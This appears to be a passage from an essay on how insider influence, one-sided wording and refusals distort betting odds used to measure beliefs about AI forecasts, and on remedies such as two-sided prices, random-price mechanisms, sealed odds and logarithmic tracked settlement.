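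An opponent with no special knowledge of AI can still have an advantage if he writes the terms. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI will run a company by itself by 2030, and Owen offers her, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it happens. His terms exclude any company with a human director. If the law requires every company to have one, the ticket is worthless, however good AI becomes. But writing the terms doesn't guarantee a win. Barnett and Besiroglu chose all seven events in their bet and still had to concede.

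Some bettors can make the claim they are betting on true or false. Wolfgang Spohn argued that a person's willingness to bet on their own action depends on how much they stand to gain, not on the odds. Suppose a manager at an AI company can release a model in June, but waiting is worth $10,000 to her. Tickets that pay $1 if the model is released in June cost 50 cents. If she can buy only 100, she would gain $50 by buying them and releasing the model, so she waits. If she can buy 30,000, she would gain $15,000, so she buys them and releases it. The price is the same in both cases, so her decision to buy doesn't reveal how likely she thinks a June release is. Rabinowicz and Eriksson argue that the problem extends to any future action that a bet might influence.

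Someone who controls the condition of a conditional bet can also cancel the bet when they would lose it. Suppose Owen sells Ruth a ticket that pays $1 if a company's next model scores 90% on the research test, with a refund if the company doesn't release it by June. Ruth thinks the model has a 40% chance of scoring 90% if it is released by June. If Owen controls the release and has seen the internal results, he can delay a model that would pass and refund her, or release one that would fail and keep her money. If Ruth thinks one seller in five is in this position, the ticket is worth 0.32/0.92, or about 35 cents, to her instead of 40.

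Exchanges can forbid such bets. CryptoPotato reports that Kalshi bars anyone with direct influence over an event from trading on it, and that in April it banned three political candidates who had bet on their own races. The rule is harder to enforce on private bets, or on an engineer whose influence over a release isn't visible outside the company.

### Remedies

The simplest improvement is to ask Ruth for two prices, one for buying and one for selling. This stops an observer from mistaking a single refusal for a low or high credence, though she remains suspicious. If she is equally suspicious of buyers and sellers, the observer can also recover her original credence. Her prices of 25.5 and 34.9 cents imply odds of 0.343 and 0.536. The square root of their product is 0.429, or 3 to 7, which is a credence of 30%. This calculation fails if she thinks only one side has inside information, and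 she might also quote two prices because her opinion is vague.

Assigning sides by lot, as Tabarrok proposed for Nate Silver, removes the suspicion. If a coin flip decides who buys after both people have agreed to the price, an insider can't choose the winning side. But a false price then costs Ruth nothing on average, as with her mispriced $5 ticket, so her accepting it reveals little about what she believes.

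A randomly drawn price works better, provided the other party has to trade. Ruth states a credence, a computer draws a price between $0 and $1, and a sponsor sells her a ticket at that price if it is below her figure or buys one from her if it is above. She has no reason to read anything into the price, and the sponsor can't back out when the bet looks bad for him, so her best strategy is to state her true credence. The obligation to trade matters more than the random price. Morris's bettors also face a price that carries no information, but either can refuse, and the gap remains. The method costs the sponsor money. If all prices are equally likely, Ruth expects to gain 29 cents per ticket at a credence of 30%, and an insider who knows the answer would gain 50 cents on average. Sun found that people misreport under a similar method when they are told how it works.

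Ruth and Owen could instead write down their odds simultaneously and seal them. This preserves what each believed before hearing from the other, but sealing the odds doesn't fully protect a money bet. Suppose they agree to trade halfway between their figures if hers is higher. She will then buy only when his evidence has led him to write a lower number than hers, which gives her a reason to write less than she believes.

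Bad wording needs a different fix. A neutral person can draft the claim, or one bettor can write it and let the other choose a side, much as Welty and colleagues drafted bets and asked researchers to pick one. The second method works only if the writer can't guess which side the other person will choose. If Owen knows that Ruth doubts the June release, he can word the claim against the side he expects her to take. Neither method protects against a bettor who already knows the release date.

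Tracked settlement removes the insider's profit, and under the logarithmic rule it also removes Ruth's reason to shade her odds. Suppose Owen always knows the answer and states 99% or 1%. Ruth expects to lose 0.867 bits to him if she states her true 30%, and 0.873 bits if she states 26%, so she can't reduce her expected loss by misreporting. But she can still refuse the wager, and Owen can still propose only claims he knows about, so their choice of which wagers to record would bias the ledger.

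Priya could prevent that by choosing the claims herself and requiring Ruth and Owen to answer every one. She could also collect sealed odds, then let each of them enter a second figure after seeing the other's. If Ruth first wrote 60%, then 50% after seeing Owen's 30%, the ledger would show both her original credence and how far his opinion had moved her.
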